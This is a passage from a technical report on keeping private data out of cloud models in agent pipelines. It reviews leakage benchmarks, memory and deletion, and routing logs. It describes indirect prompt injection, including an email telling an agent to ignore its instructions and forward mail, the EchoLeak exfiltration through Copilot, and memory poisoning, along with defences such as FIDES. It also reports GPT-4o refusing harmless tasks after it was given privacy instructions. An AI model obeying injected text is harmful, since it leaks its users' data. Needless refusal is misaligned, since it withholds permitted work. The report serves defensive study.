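The researchers then told the agents which kinds of data were sensitive, told them to use only what the task needed, and gave them worked examples. GPT-4o's leak rate fell to 8.5%, but its task completion rate also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%, often because it refused harmless work such as commenting on a post. The number of Reddit posts with a leak fell from 89 to 18, but across the other 150 tasks the number fell only from 73 to 55. Such instructions would therefore probably help an agent that mostly fills in contact forms less than the overall figure suggests.

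### Why a model discloses what it calls improper

Shao and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the flow was acceptable. The models' answers were a poor guide to their actions:

| Model | Said the flow was improper | Leaked the fact | Leaked when told to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 39.2% |
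| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |

Llama 3 8B gave the worst answers and leaked the least, partly because it was less helpful. For example, it sometimes wrote to the recipient that the information would follow separately.

A likely reason for the gap is that the question already identifies the fact, the person it concerns and the recipient, so the model only has to judge whether sharing the fact is acceptable. An agent writing an email has to notice by itself that one detail among many is a problem, while also trying to make the email useful. The model that judged helpfulness gave full marks to a GPT-4 email that disclosed somebody's school grades. Some models mentioned privacy in their reasoning but still leaked the fact.

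Also, the correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The high scores may therefore reflect general caution as well as an understanding of privacy.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues report a similar gap, but their comparison table exaggerates it. The table's privacy scores for the agents are identical to their task-completion rates. With the privacy scores from the main results, GPT-4o still does worse in action (64%) than in its answers (92%), GPT-4 Turbo does about the same in both, and the two Llama models do better in action. A model may therefore act better or worse than its answers about a disclosure suggest, so an owner has to test what the agent sends.

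### Arguments, messages between agents and reasoning text

Both benchmarks check what the agent finally writes or types. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, looked at the steps before that. Their 1,000 invented scenarios come from healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical one has 29 private fields, of which the task needs three. They ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent, and counted the runs in which an unneeded field appeared:

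| Where the field appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None sent | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None used | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding the second agent reduced the private information in the final answers but increased leakage across the whole system, because the coordinator tended to pass on everything it had. In one workflow, a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to the agent that checked the details, then gave the user an appointment confirmation that didn't expose the record.

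Checks on final answers miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. The abstract's figure is 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is the share of all runs, including those without a leak, in which the final answer was clean and another channel leaked.

Under El Yagoubi and colleagues' strict definition, a message counts as a leak even if both agents run on the same computer. For a privacy router, the risk depends on where the second agent runs. If a local coordinator delegates to a cloud model, the provider receives every message between them. If both agents are local, the main risk is that the messages stay in memory after the run or that somebody reads them later.

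Tool arguments pose a more immediate risk because many tools belong to other companies. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, the agents put unneeded private data into arguments in 62% to 86% of scenarios. The web search in Maria's run needed only "school staff medical leave form". The extra words came from recent details in the history about her treatment and job.

Agents' logs often store reasoning text, which a model writes while working towards an answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put private data into tool arguments in 74% of scenarios, but private data reached its logs in 85%, so it sometimes included a detail in its reasoning that it did not send. A 2025 study by Green and colleagues, cited by El Yagoubi and colleagues, found that reasoning models often repeat private data in this text even when the final answer contains none, and that longer reasoning makes this more likely.

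If a cloud model writes the reasoning, its provider already has the data, and the additional risk comes from the logs. A local model's reasoning is safe only while it stays on the device. A program that adds that reasoning to the history and later sends the history to the cloud discloses all of it. The router should therefore delete reasoning text before a cloud call.

These benchmarks tested models that are now well out of date, so the leak rates they measured may not apply to current models, but data can still leave by the same routes.

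### Hostile instructions in emails and web pages

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the text it is working on in the same stream, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for a command. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent has to summarise a user's recent emails, and one email contains a command for the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

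The attack works only if the same run can read private data, read the attacker's text and send something out. Maria's agent can do all three. Running the model locally doesn't prevent the attack, because the agent on her laptop has the same mailbox and tools.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed an attack of this kind, called EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

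The hostile text doesn't have to look like a command. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that agents missing a piece of information tend to fetch it from sources they weren't authorised to use, and that misleading guidance on a website can get them to disclose what they have collected. For example, a web form could ask for "any letter that confirms your dates", and an agent trying to complete it might open Maria's health folder to find one.

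This is a problem for a privacy router because redaction creates such gaps. If the router hides Maria's staff number and the form requires it, the agent may search her files for it and read much else in the process. It is safer to let the agent use a placeholder, which the device replaces with the real number when it submits the form.

Accidental leaks may still be the larger problem. In *AgentLeak*, messages between agents leaked in 69% of runs with no attack, 71% with a weak attack and 66% with a strong one. The paper reports an 80% success rate for attacks, but that figure appears to count any leak in an attacked run, including leaks that would have happened anyway.

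### Filtering every tool output

The most direct remedy is to run the detector on each tool output before the program adds it to the history. The detector needs one placeholder table for the whole run, so that Maria is PERSON_1 in the hospital's letter, the staff list and the final email. The router also has to check arguments before they go to a tool, with a different rule for each tool. The device restores the head teacher's real address just before calling the email tool, which needs it. The search tool needs no names, and the router should block any query that contains a placeholder or a term from the owner's list.

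El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter on messages between agents and on shared memory, using 120 scenarios. Leaks through those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the second agent needed data that the filter had removed. Leaks in the final answer hardly changed (from 8.2% to 8.1%) because the filter didn't cover them. In a separate comparison, filtering only the final answer cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left leaks through the internal channels at 31%.

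A real router would probably do worse than the 2.4%. The test filter had a list of every private field and knew which ones the task needed, whereas a router has to work out both. Tool outputs are also long, which gives a detector more chances to miss something. Agents paraphrase too, so a model might write that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" where the record has only a diagnostic code. In a test of the benchmark's own leak detectors, pattern rules and entity recognition together found only 18% of leaks, and a language model found most of the rest.

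A language model doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove irrelevant details from the user's data before the agent started, and separately had a model check the final output. Neither method worked well enough for them to recommend it.

### Labels that follow the data

Filters have to detect private text again at every step. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data when it enters the run and keeps the label attached as the data moves. If the phrase "the day unit on Tuesdays" came from a letter labelled medical, the router doesn't need to detect from the wording that it is medical. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES that works this way.

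Each item gets two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two items, the result may go only to people who were allowed to read both. Suppose the hospital's letter has the readers {Maria, hospital} and the staff list has {Maria, head teacher, school office}. Text that draws on both has the readers

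{Maria, hospital} ∩ {Maria, head teacher, school office} = {Maria}

and the agent can't send it to anyone else. Integrity works the other way round, in that one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against two rules. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. An action that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is on the list of readers. The model doesn't run the check, so an email that manipulates the model can't bypass it.

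On its own, this would stop most useful work. Nobody can tell which parts of the history influenced a model's next step, so FIDES has to assume they all did. Once the agent has read one outside email, FIDES must treat everything it does as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping such text out of the history. It stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the email.

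If the plan depends on the email's contents, a second model with no access to tools can read the email and answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an attacker's instructions or a patient's record, so the owner can allow it through. In Maria's run, the second model could return only the start date of her treatment. A date within a given year carries about 8.5 bits, and the owner can choose to let that much go to the head teacher.

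FIDES was built to stop injected instructions, and Costa and colleagues tested it against them with AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its checks, none did. The first two columns of figures give the average share of tasks completed over the four settings, when there was no attack:

| System | All tasks | Chat tasks | Successful attacks |
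|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 42% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks | 50% | 48% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues say FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but this is true only if the basic agent has to pass the same checks. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES loses about two-fifths of the tasks. Some of these losses are intended, since several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Others occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of variables. With o1, a stronger model, the lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points, so FIDES may well lose fewer tasks with current models.

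FIDES treats the planning model as trusted and doesn't check what goes to it, so the hospital's letter could still reach a cloud provider. A privacy router has to change this by treating each call to a cloud model as an action that sends information, with the provider as a recipient. Costa and colleagues' framework allows for such a check. The second model, which reads the hidden text, would then have to run locally.

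Labels have other limits. Like source rules, they protect only what somebody has marked as private. The order of tool calls can also reveal private information. For example, opening an oncology clinic's booking page suggests that the user may have cancer, even before the agent enters any text. Hostile text can still corrupt a result, for example by getting the second model to return an empty summary.

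In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers no longer have to build the label system themselves, but they still have to choose the labels and the rules.

### Least access for each tool

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that a mistake or an injected instruction could make an agent do anything its user could ask of it. The owner should therefore limit the agent to the actions its task requires, since it can't leak a file it can't open. Maria's agent needs to search one sender's emails and write to one address, so it shouldn't be able to delete messages, read her health folder or write to strangers.

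The program has to enforce these limits. *GapLeak* distinguishes what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach, and finds that instructing agents to use the minimum only partly reduces disclosure and lowers the number of tasks they complete. In earlier designs such as AirGapAgent, one model selects the data the task needs and gives the agent only that. This helps, but if the mailbox is still connected, the agent can search it for anything it finds missing.

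A simple version has the model list the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, then disconnects the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. It can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs, such as email in Maria's task.

How many tasks the restrictions block depends on how well the owner predicts what each task requires, since removing a tool blocks only the tasks that use it. Granting permissions for each task and revoking them when it ends should block fewer tasks than one strict setting for everything, but someone has to define the kinds of task in advance.

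### A fixed format for what reaches the cloud

The remaining remedy is to keep the whole agent loop on the device and let only one kind of message out. *Building a Privacy-Aware Personal Agent with Microsoft Foundry Local*, published on Microsoft's community blog in November 2026, describes an example. Yixuan Li, a master's student at Imperial College London, built the agent with Foundry Local, Microsoft's software for running models on a user's computer. Qwen 2.5 7B runs locally, plans the work and uses the tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which runs in the cloud, can improve the result of a single subtask but can't access the files.

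After each subtask, the program redacts the instruction and the local result together, so both use the same placeholders. Presidio finds the private values, and a local model can add others that depend on context. The program then fills in an "envelope" with five fields: an identifier, the kind of task, the redacted instruction, the redacted context, and requirements such as keeping all citations. The envelope has no field for raw tool output or the placeholder table, so a programmer can't accidentally include either by passing on the whole state of the run.

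Fixed rules then decide whether the envelope may go to the cloud. The subtask stays local if redaction failed, if the text contains a critical secret, if the cloud is unavailable, or if the run has used up its allowance of cloud calls. If none of these applies, the router then uses a score based partly on the local model's confidence to decide whether the cloud model would help. This is the order recommended earlier for choosing a route.

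The program also checks the cloud model's reply. If the reply contains an original private value, an invented placeholder or new personal information, or has lost a required field or citation, the program rejects it and uses the local result. Otherwise, it combines the reply with the local evidence and replaces the placeholders with the original values on the device. It does this before the next subtask begins, so the cloud model's improvements can influence later steps.

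The synthetic benchmark included tasks such as identifying the current contract among several conflicting ones and preparing a briefing from a calendar entry and related emails. The article reports that, over 405 runs, selective help from the cloud improved quality over local work while raw sensitive evidence stayed on the device. An owner would also want to know how much quality is lost compared with giving the cloud model everything. Minions, the closest comparison, lost only about 2% of GPT-4o's accuracy, but it sends the cloud model unredacted extracts, so a redacted envelope might lose more.

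The word "raw" matters in the article's claim because a fixed set of fields controls which objects can leave, but not what the text in them reveals. Two of the five fields hold free text, and "a school nurse of 43 who starts chemotherapy in January" would fit into either if the detectors didn't flag it.

An earlier Microsoft tutorial is stricter. Its local model reads a medical lab report and sends the cloud only a structured summary. The owner could go further and replace free text with fixed choices. Suppose a request for a letter could specify only one of eight kinds of letter, a length of leave from 1 to 52 weeks and one of four levels of formality. Even if an attacker controlled the local model, it could send only 1,664 different messages (8 × 52 × 4), so each would carry less than 11 bits. But the cloud model could help only with requests that somebody had foreseen.

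### What the remedies cost

The measured costs come from different tasks and models, so they don't rank the remedies:

| Remedy | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction with examples, GPT-4o | 45.5% | 41.5% | Leaks fell from 36.2% to 8.5% |
| Filter on messages and memory | 78.6% | 73.9% | Leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4% |
| Labels and checks (FIDES), GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | Successful attacks fell from 152 to 0 |

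An instruction is easy to add but guarantees nothing. Labels give the strongest protection but add the most overhead, so it makes sense to reserve them for runs that can both read private files and send messages. Filters suit the other runs, and narrow permissions belong in every run.

### Maria's run with the controls in place

A local model now plans the run. The mail tool can search only for messages from the hospital, and its output goes into a variable labelled for Maria alone. A second local model reads the letter and returns one date. The router allows only general terms in the web search, so the search company receives "school staff medical leave form".

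The cloud model gets an envelope with an instruction to write an email formally requesting eight weeks' medical leave from DATE_1, signed PERSON_1. It doesn't need the real date to write the email, so nothing from the hospital reaches the provider. The device fills in the date and Maria's name, and the program shows her the finished email and the address before sending it. The log records which tools ran and which checks they passed, but not the text of the email.

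## Controlling what conversation history and memory carry forward

A letter that the router keeps on Maria's laptop can still reach the cloud one message later. Suppose the local model answers her original request, and she then types "make it shorter". The new message contains no name, number or illness, so the router sends it to the cloud model. Chat programs normally attach the earlier turns to each new message, since "it" would be meaningless without them. The provider therefore receives her original request and the finished letter, including the mention of chemotherapy.

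The router fails because it checks only the new message but sends the whole history. *IslandRun* (Malepati, 2025) describes a router that filters the history whenever a conversation moves from a more private machine to a less private one. As printed, though, its algorithm compares the new destination only with the previous one. If Maria's second message goes to the cloud with a filtered history and her third goes there too, the algorithm doesn't call the filter for the third, because the two destinations are equally private. Her original text would then be sent, unless the program had saved the filtered copy. Elsewhere in the paper, Malepati requires filtering for every call to a public cloud model, which is the safer rule.

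### Fixing the route, splitting the history or filtering it again

The simplest fix is to keep the whole conversation local once any turn has to stay local. But the weaker local model then also answers every harmless question that follows, and a long conversation may exceed its input limit.

A program can instead keep a separate history for each model, so that the cloud model sees only the turns it has already handled. This keeps private turns out of later cloud requests, but the cloud model can then receive a message such as "make it shorter" without the text it refers to. The router therefore has to recognise when a message refers to a private turn, which is hardest when the message is very short.

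The third option is to run the detector and rewriter over the full history before each cloud call. The cloud model stays available, but a 20-turn conversation needs 210 single-turn checks (1 + 2 + … + 20) instead of 20, unless the program saves the filtered copies. As with tool outputs and long documents, the filter must use one placeholder table for the whole conversation and combine what it finds in separate turns.

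A fixed route is the best default for a conversation as short as Maria's. Filtering again is worth the effort in long conversations where the cloud model's help matters.

### How an agent's memory works

Starting a new conversation clears the history but not an agent's long-term memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how agents usually update this memory. When new messages arrive, the program searches for related memories and gives both to a language model. The model writes new memories, which may be single facts ("Alice moved to Lyon"), corrections to older facts or summaries of a session. The program converts each new memory into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to an index. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a later search can find a memory that shares no words with the new request.

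The model writes some memories based on other memories. In one test, it produced 967 of them from 2,795 conversation turns. Other assistants put all stored memories at the start of every new conversation instead of searching them.

Memories can also include guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about an invented person and had them update a profile over eight rounds. GPT-5.5's profiles ended with an average of 125 inferred attributes, and GPT-5.4-nano's with 15. It also told the models to keep earlier attributes, which inflated the totals, but they are still useful for comparing the models.

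### How a detail changes form

Each time a model rewrites a memory, a private detail can lose the words that a filter looks for. Maria's illness might go through these forms:

| Stage | What the memory holds | Does a search for "chemotherapy" find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | "eight weeks' leave for chemotherapy" | Yes |
| Extracted fact | "Maria starts cancer treatment in January" | No |
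| Session summary | "Avoid Tuesdays, when Maria is at the day unit" | No |
| Inferred preference | "Prefers short tasks because she tires easily" | No |
| Embedding | Several hundred numbers | No |

A local model that classifies text by its meaning should catch the extracted fact and might catch the summary. It would probably leave the preference in, because little about it looks private. Labels like those for tool outputs work better, as long as each new memory keeps the labels of the text it came from.

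A memory can also disclose a fact even if no one sees the memory's text. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a medical restriction and uses it to propose an appointment. The booking service sees only the chosen time, but a regular pattern of times can be revealing.

### Facts that are private only in combination

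Labels don't help when no single record seems to need one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built 288 synthetic cases in which several sessions together link a person to a sensitive service. In one example, a user gives an appointment date in one session, mentions a booking code in another, and later finds a directory entry showing that the code stands for counselling at a particular clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the connection, such as writing a packing list.

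Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems, using Qwen3.5-9B to write the answers. At least two of three answers stated the full connection in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system, and in 22.9% of cases when the model received the original conversations instead of memories.

For a privacy router, the model's input matters more than its output. The retrieved memories contained the service, the place and the date in 60% to 100% of trials. If the model had run in the cloud, its provider would have received all three and could have connected them, regardless of what the answer contained.

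The researchers then tried five remedies on two of the systems:

| Remedy | A-Mem: cases disclosed | A-Mem: tasks completed | MemGPT: cases disclosed | MemGPT: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 5.9% | 20.9% |
| Masking personal values | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Removing names and codes that records share | 5.6% | 19.2% | 1.4% | 20.6% |
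| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 0.3% | 28.1% |

Without memory, the model completed 12.8% of the tasks, so masking was worse than having no memory. Filtering the answer looks best partly because some tasks counted leaving out private details as part of success. It also happens too late to keep anything from a cloud provider. Before a cloud call, a router can retrieve fewer records or remove shared names. Removing the names barely changed the completion rate, but it made answers less helpful on tasks that depended on the records' content.

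### Memories used in the wrong setting

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants apply contextual integrity to what they remember. The researchers invented 10 people with an average of 147 personal details each, and paired each person with about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 judged which details each task needed and which would be inappropriate to share, from the viewpoints of three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Each model then wrote the message for each task five times, with all the person's details in its prompt.

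| Model | Details revealed at least once where inappropriate | Necessary details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column shows the share of details leaked across all messages, not in each one. GPT-5 had inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. Writing each message five times raised this to 25.1%. Small risks add up over many messages, so a detail with a 0.25% chance of appearing in any one message has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 40.

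Models usually chose the right subject but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial details it needed, but also 14% of those it didn't need. In a cruder failure, a message about a lease told the landlord that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. Stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary details along with inappropriate ones. Letting a Qwen model reason first reduced violations with little downside.

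The benchmark has weaknesses. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided it because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and much of the released data lacks labels. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table. Owners who train their own local model should still repeat this kind of test afterwards, because *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it share memories in the wrong setting.

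The test's design suggests a larger exposure for anyone using a cloud model, because every prompt contained all 147 details although the average task needed about seven. A provider would have received the other 140 or so even if the message itself revealed none of them. The device should therefore select only the memories each task needs before it calls the cloud.

### Getting stored records out of an agent

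People can also extract memories deliberately. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents built on GPT-4o, one for querying health records and one for online shopping. Each stored 200 past requests and retrieved the three or four most similar ones as examples for a new task. The researchers used 30 prompts designed to make the agent repeat those examples, and recovered 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

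A larger memory leaked more records but a smaller share of its total. The health agent revealed 31 requests when it had 50 stored and 59 when it had 500. Retrieving more records for each task also increased the leak.

In this experiment all users shared one memory, so one person could extract another's requests. Giving each user a separate memory prevents that, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that it isn't enough. In that study, the attacker controlled a tool the agent used. Text from the tool entered the agent's memory and kept influencing the agent in later sessions. The attack extracted 80% of the user's records, or 47% when limited to 20 triggers. Storing the memory locally doesn't prevent this. The labels that mark text as untrusted and the argument checks that protect a single run therefore have to cover memory too.

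### How separate requests add up

A provider can build a memory of its own from the requests it receives. Suppose Maria mentions in one conversation that she is a school nurse aged 43, and in another that she is a school nurse having chemotherapy. With the invented figures used earlier, 600 people fit the first description and 100 fit the second. If the provider can tell that the same person wrote both, it can narrow the candidates to three.

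Stable stand-ins make it easy for the provider to link conversations about the same person. If the router always replaces a certain pupil's name with "Thomas Reed", the provider can collect everything Maria asks about Thomas Reed. PERSON_1 is less distinctive because it appears in many users' prompts, but PERSON_47 stands out if the router keeps one numbered list for a year. The router should therefore keep stand-ins the same within a conversation and change them for the next one.

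*PlanTwin* proves that with fresh random labels in each session, the disclosed fields link two sessions only where those fields overlap. A rarer overlap is stronger evidence that one person wrote both. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a certain combination of details. The chance that two requests both show it is 1 in 1,000 if one person wrote both and 1 in 1,000,000 if two unrelated people did, so a match is 1,000 times as likely with a single author. *Veil-Then-Reveal* also changes its surrogates between sessions, but it offers no guarantee about details the detector missed or what the context reveals.

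*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) measured how well real conversations can be linked without stand-ins or account names. The study used about 172,500 conversations from WildChat and 4,000 from SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' conversations with coding agents. Both collections had already been filtered for personal information. The researchers treated the older three-quarters of each collection as the provider's records, then matched the newest conversations to known users by comparing embeddings.

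With the threshold set so that no more than 10% of users without earlier records got a false match, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the SWE-Chat users and up to 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing reached at most 5% and 1%, respectively. A rewriter that replaced identifiers with stable placeholders and removed habits such as emoji and catchphrases made almost no difference, probably because people keep returning to the same subjects.

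The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 users, and programmers who work on one project for months are unusually easy to link. The attack also counts as a success if it links just one of a person's conversations. The WildChat result is closer to Maria's situation if she uses a service that hides her account. If all her requests go through one account, the provider can link them without an attack.

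Linking conversations doesn't necessarily reveal a name. Ko and colleagues gave a Gemini agent with web search 30 masked ChatGPT conversations that contained private matters, and let it combine clues across them. It made one identification that they could confirm.

### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can sometimes recover text from its embedding, so owners who store embeddings without the text are wrong to assume that nobody can read them. The attacker trains one model to guess the text from the embedding and another to correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the stored one. In 2023, Morris and colleagues used this method to recover 92% of short passages exactly in their best setting.

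Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the method on newer embedding models, using 800 health-related instructions and 800 general ones, all 60 to 80 characters long. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of the health-related instructions and 24.5% of the general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. The health-related instructions were prompts about medical topics, and many had predictable openings such as "What are the symptoms of", so clinical notes might be harder to recover. They didn't measure the recovery of names or numbers separately.

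But stored memories are typically about that long. For example, "Maria Keller is having chemotherapy and will be away for eight weeks" has 68 characters. Adding noise to the embeddings may help, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents an attack specifically for noisy embeddings. An owner should protect embeddings as carefully as the text.

Memory stored locally can also leak more directly if the program calls a cloud service to calculate the embeddings, because that service receives every memory in plain text. Running a small embedding model on the device avoids this.

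### Copies that survive deletion

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that with most memory systems, asking an agent to forget something never changes what is already stored. The simplest system saved the request like any other message, so "please forget my chemotherapy" would add another record of the chemotherapy. Another system, LangMem, sometimes deleted information that nobody had asked it to remove, including a street address.

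Many systems implement forgetting by ranking older memories lower in search results. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the right query can still retrieve them.

Even after a record is deleted, its content may remain in summaries made from it. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared several deletion methods and found that deleting only the original record left as much of its content in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from the remaining records, deleting the summary, or replacing the passage with a marker each removed everything the test could detect. All three methods require the program to know which summaries came from which records.

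Facts that can be inferred from several records together are especially hard to delete. For example, one memory might name Maria's doctor and another might mention that this doctor runs a cancer clinic. Neither contains the word "chemotherapy", so a search based on her request may miss both. In 12 of 16 test set-ups in *MemCut* (2026), such facts were the easiest to recover after a cleanup.

The storage software keeps copies as well. *Forget the Lineage* reports that deleted text can remain in unused parts of a database file, in index files and in backups. The paper also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a memory layer for agents, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

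Synchronisation copies private memories to other machines. Malepati treats a user's laptop, phone, television and car as one trusted group that shares data without filtering. This is convenient, but other people in the house may use the television. If the devices synchronise through an ordinary cloud account, the storage company also receives the memories, even if the router never sent them to a model. A phone that was offline during a deletion may later copy the old record back. The owner should either turn synchronisation off for private memories or encrypt them with a key that only the devices hold, and should also synchronise deletions.

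### What to store and for how long

The safest memory holds only what a later task is likely to need, in the least revealing form. Maria's agent may need to know when she is away, but it seldom needs the reason. If it does, it can open the hospital's letter again. Each record should carry its source, its permitted uses and an expiry date:

| Information | Source | Permitted use | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
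| Prefers short, formal letters | Maria's message | Any model | After a year without use |
| Staff number | Maria's message | The device inserts it into school forms | When she leaves the school |
| Away for eight weeks from January | Hospital's letter | Local model and calendar | End of her leave |
| Chemotherapy | Hospital's letter | Not stored | None needed |
| A pupil's eating disorder | Maria, about someone else | Not stored | None needed |

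A memory written from several others should list them all, inherit all their restrictions, and expire as soon as the first of them does. When a memory expires, the program should delete it and everything written from it. If a memory must be stored in the cloud, the device can replace private details with placeholders before storing it and restore them after retrieval. *DP-MemView* (2026) reports that two earlier systems do this. The placeholders have to stay the same for as long as the memory lasts, which brings back the linking problem.

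### Testing a deletion

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring deletion separately from how well the agent performs its tasks, because an agent can do a task well while a deleted fact still influences the answer. The owner can run such a test with invented facts:

1. **Plant the facts.** Use at least 30, and make some of them follow only from two records together. Let the agent summarise them over several sessions and synchronise them to a second device.
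2. **Delete them the way a user would.** Use the same button or request, not a direct edit of the database.
3. **Search the files.** Look in the database, index, history tables, logs and backups. An agent that no longer mentions a fact may still have it stored.
4. **Ask indirect questions.** Avoid the words of the original fact, and put the same questions to an agent that never had it, since a model sometimes guesses correctly.
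5. **Try to bring the facts back.** Restart the program, reconnect a device that was offline during the deletion, restore a backup, and repeat the search and the questions.
6. **Check what should remain.** Count any unrelated memories that the deletion removed.

Recovering none of 30 facts shows only that the true survival rate is probably below 10% (by the 3/n rule). The test also covers only the owner's systems. If an earlier cloud call included the memory, the provider keeps its copy for as long as its retention rules allow.

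## What the routing choice and its records reveal

Deleting a memory doesn't delete the record of which model handled the request that produced it. If a router keeps sensitive requests local, that record shows whether the router classified each request as sensitive, even if it contains none of the request's text.

Suppose Maria's school runs the local model on its own server, and a gateway relays staff requests to either model. The school has turned off the logging of message text. After Maria asks for her letter, the log might look like this:

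| Time | Caller | Model | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:41:03 | m.keller | Local | 61 |
| 12:41:09 | m.keller | Cloud | 34 |
| 12:41:15 | m.keller | Local | 240 |
| 12:58:30 | m.keller | Cloud | 19 |

The first three log entries show the local model rewriting her request for the letter, the cloud model drafting a reply, and the local model finishing it. The last entry is a question about getting ink out of a shirt. The cloud provider never received the word "chemotherapy", but a colleague who reads the log can tell which of the two requests was private.

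In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, a tenth were sensitive, and the router kept 950 sensitive and 900 harmless ones local. A "local" entry therefore raises the chance that a request was sensitive from 10% to 51%, and a "cloud" entry lowers it to 0.6%. A more accurate router makes the record more revealing. If the router kept only 1% of the harmless requests local instead of 10%, a "local" entry would mean a 91% chance that the request was sensitive.

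Entries also add up. Suppose the router keeps 10% of an ordinary colleague's requests local, and 40% of the requests from someone in medical treatment. If 7 of Maria's last 20 requests stayed local, that count is about 84 times as likely for someone in treatment:

(0.4/0.1)⁷ × (0.6/0.9)¹³ ≈ 84

This assumes that everyone not in treatment has the same 10% rate, but a counsellor who writes about pupils all day would look like a patient.

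### Who can read the records

Chen surveyed the documentation and source code of eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six of them (OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS) can keep the model and time of each request, linked to the caller, while content logging is off. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. AWS also records the caller and the requested model by default for ordinary calls to Bedrock, its model service. Several groups of people can read such records:

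| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Gateway administrator | The model, time, token count and cost of each request, often with the user or access key |
| Any member of an OpenRouter organisation | The model, cost and timing of every member's requests |
| Security team | The caller, model and time of each request, once the logs reach its monitoring system |
| Finance department | Totals by model and by hour or day, on some platforms for each person |
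| Gateway vendor and outside monitoring services | Details of each request, even in privacy modes that remove the text |

An administrator who wanted to spy on colleagues could use the routing record to learn about their past requests. Turning on content logging would capture only future requests and might break the school's rules. The routing record may also be kept longer than the text of the messages. Helicone's self-hosted version sets a three-month limit on stored messages but not on the other details, and LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs by default.

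### Chen's measurements

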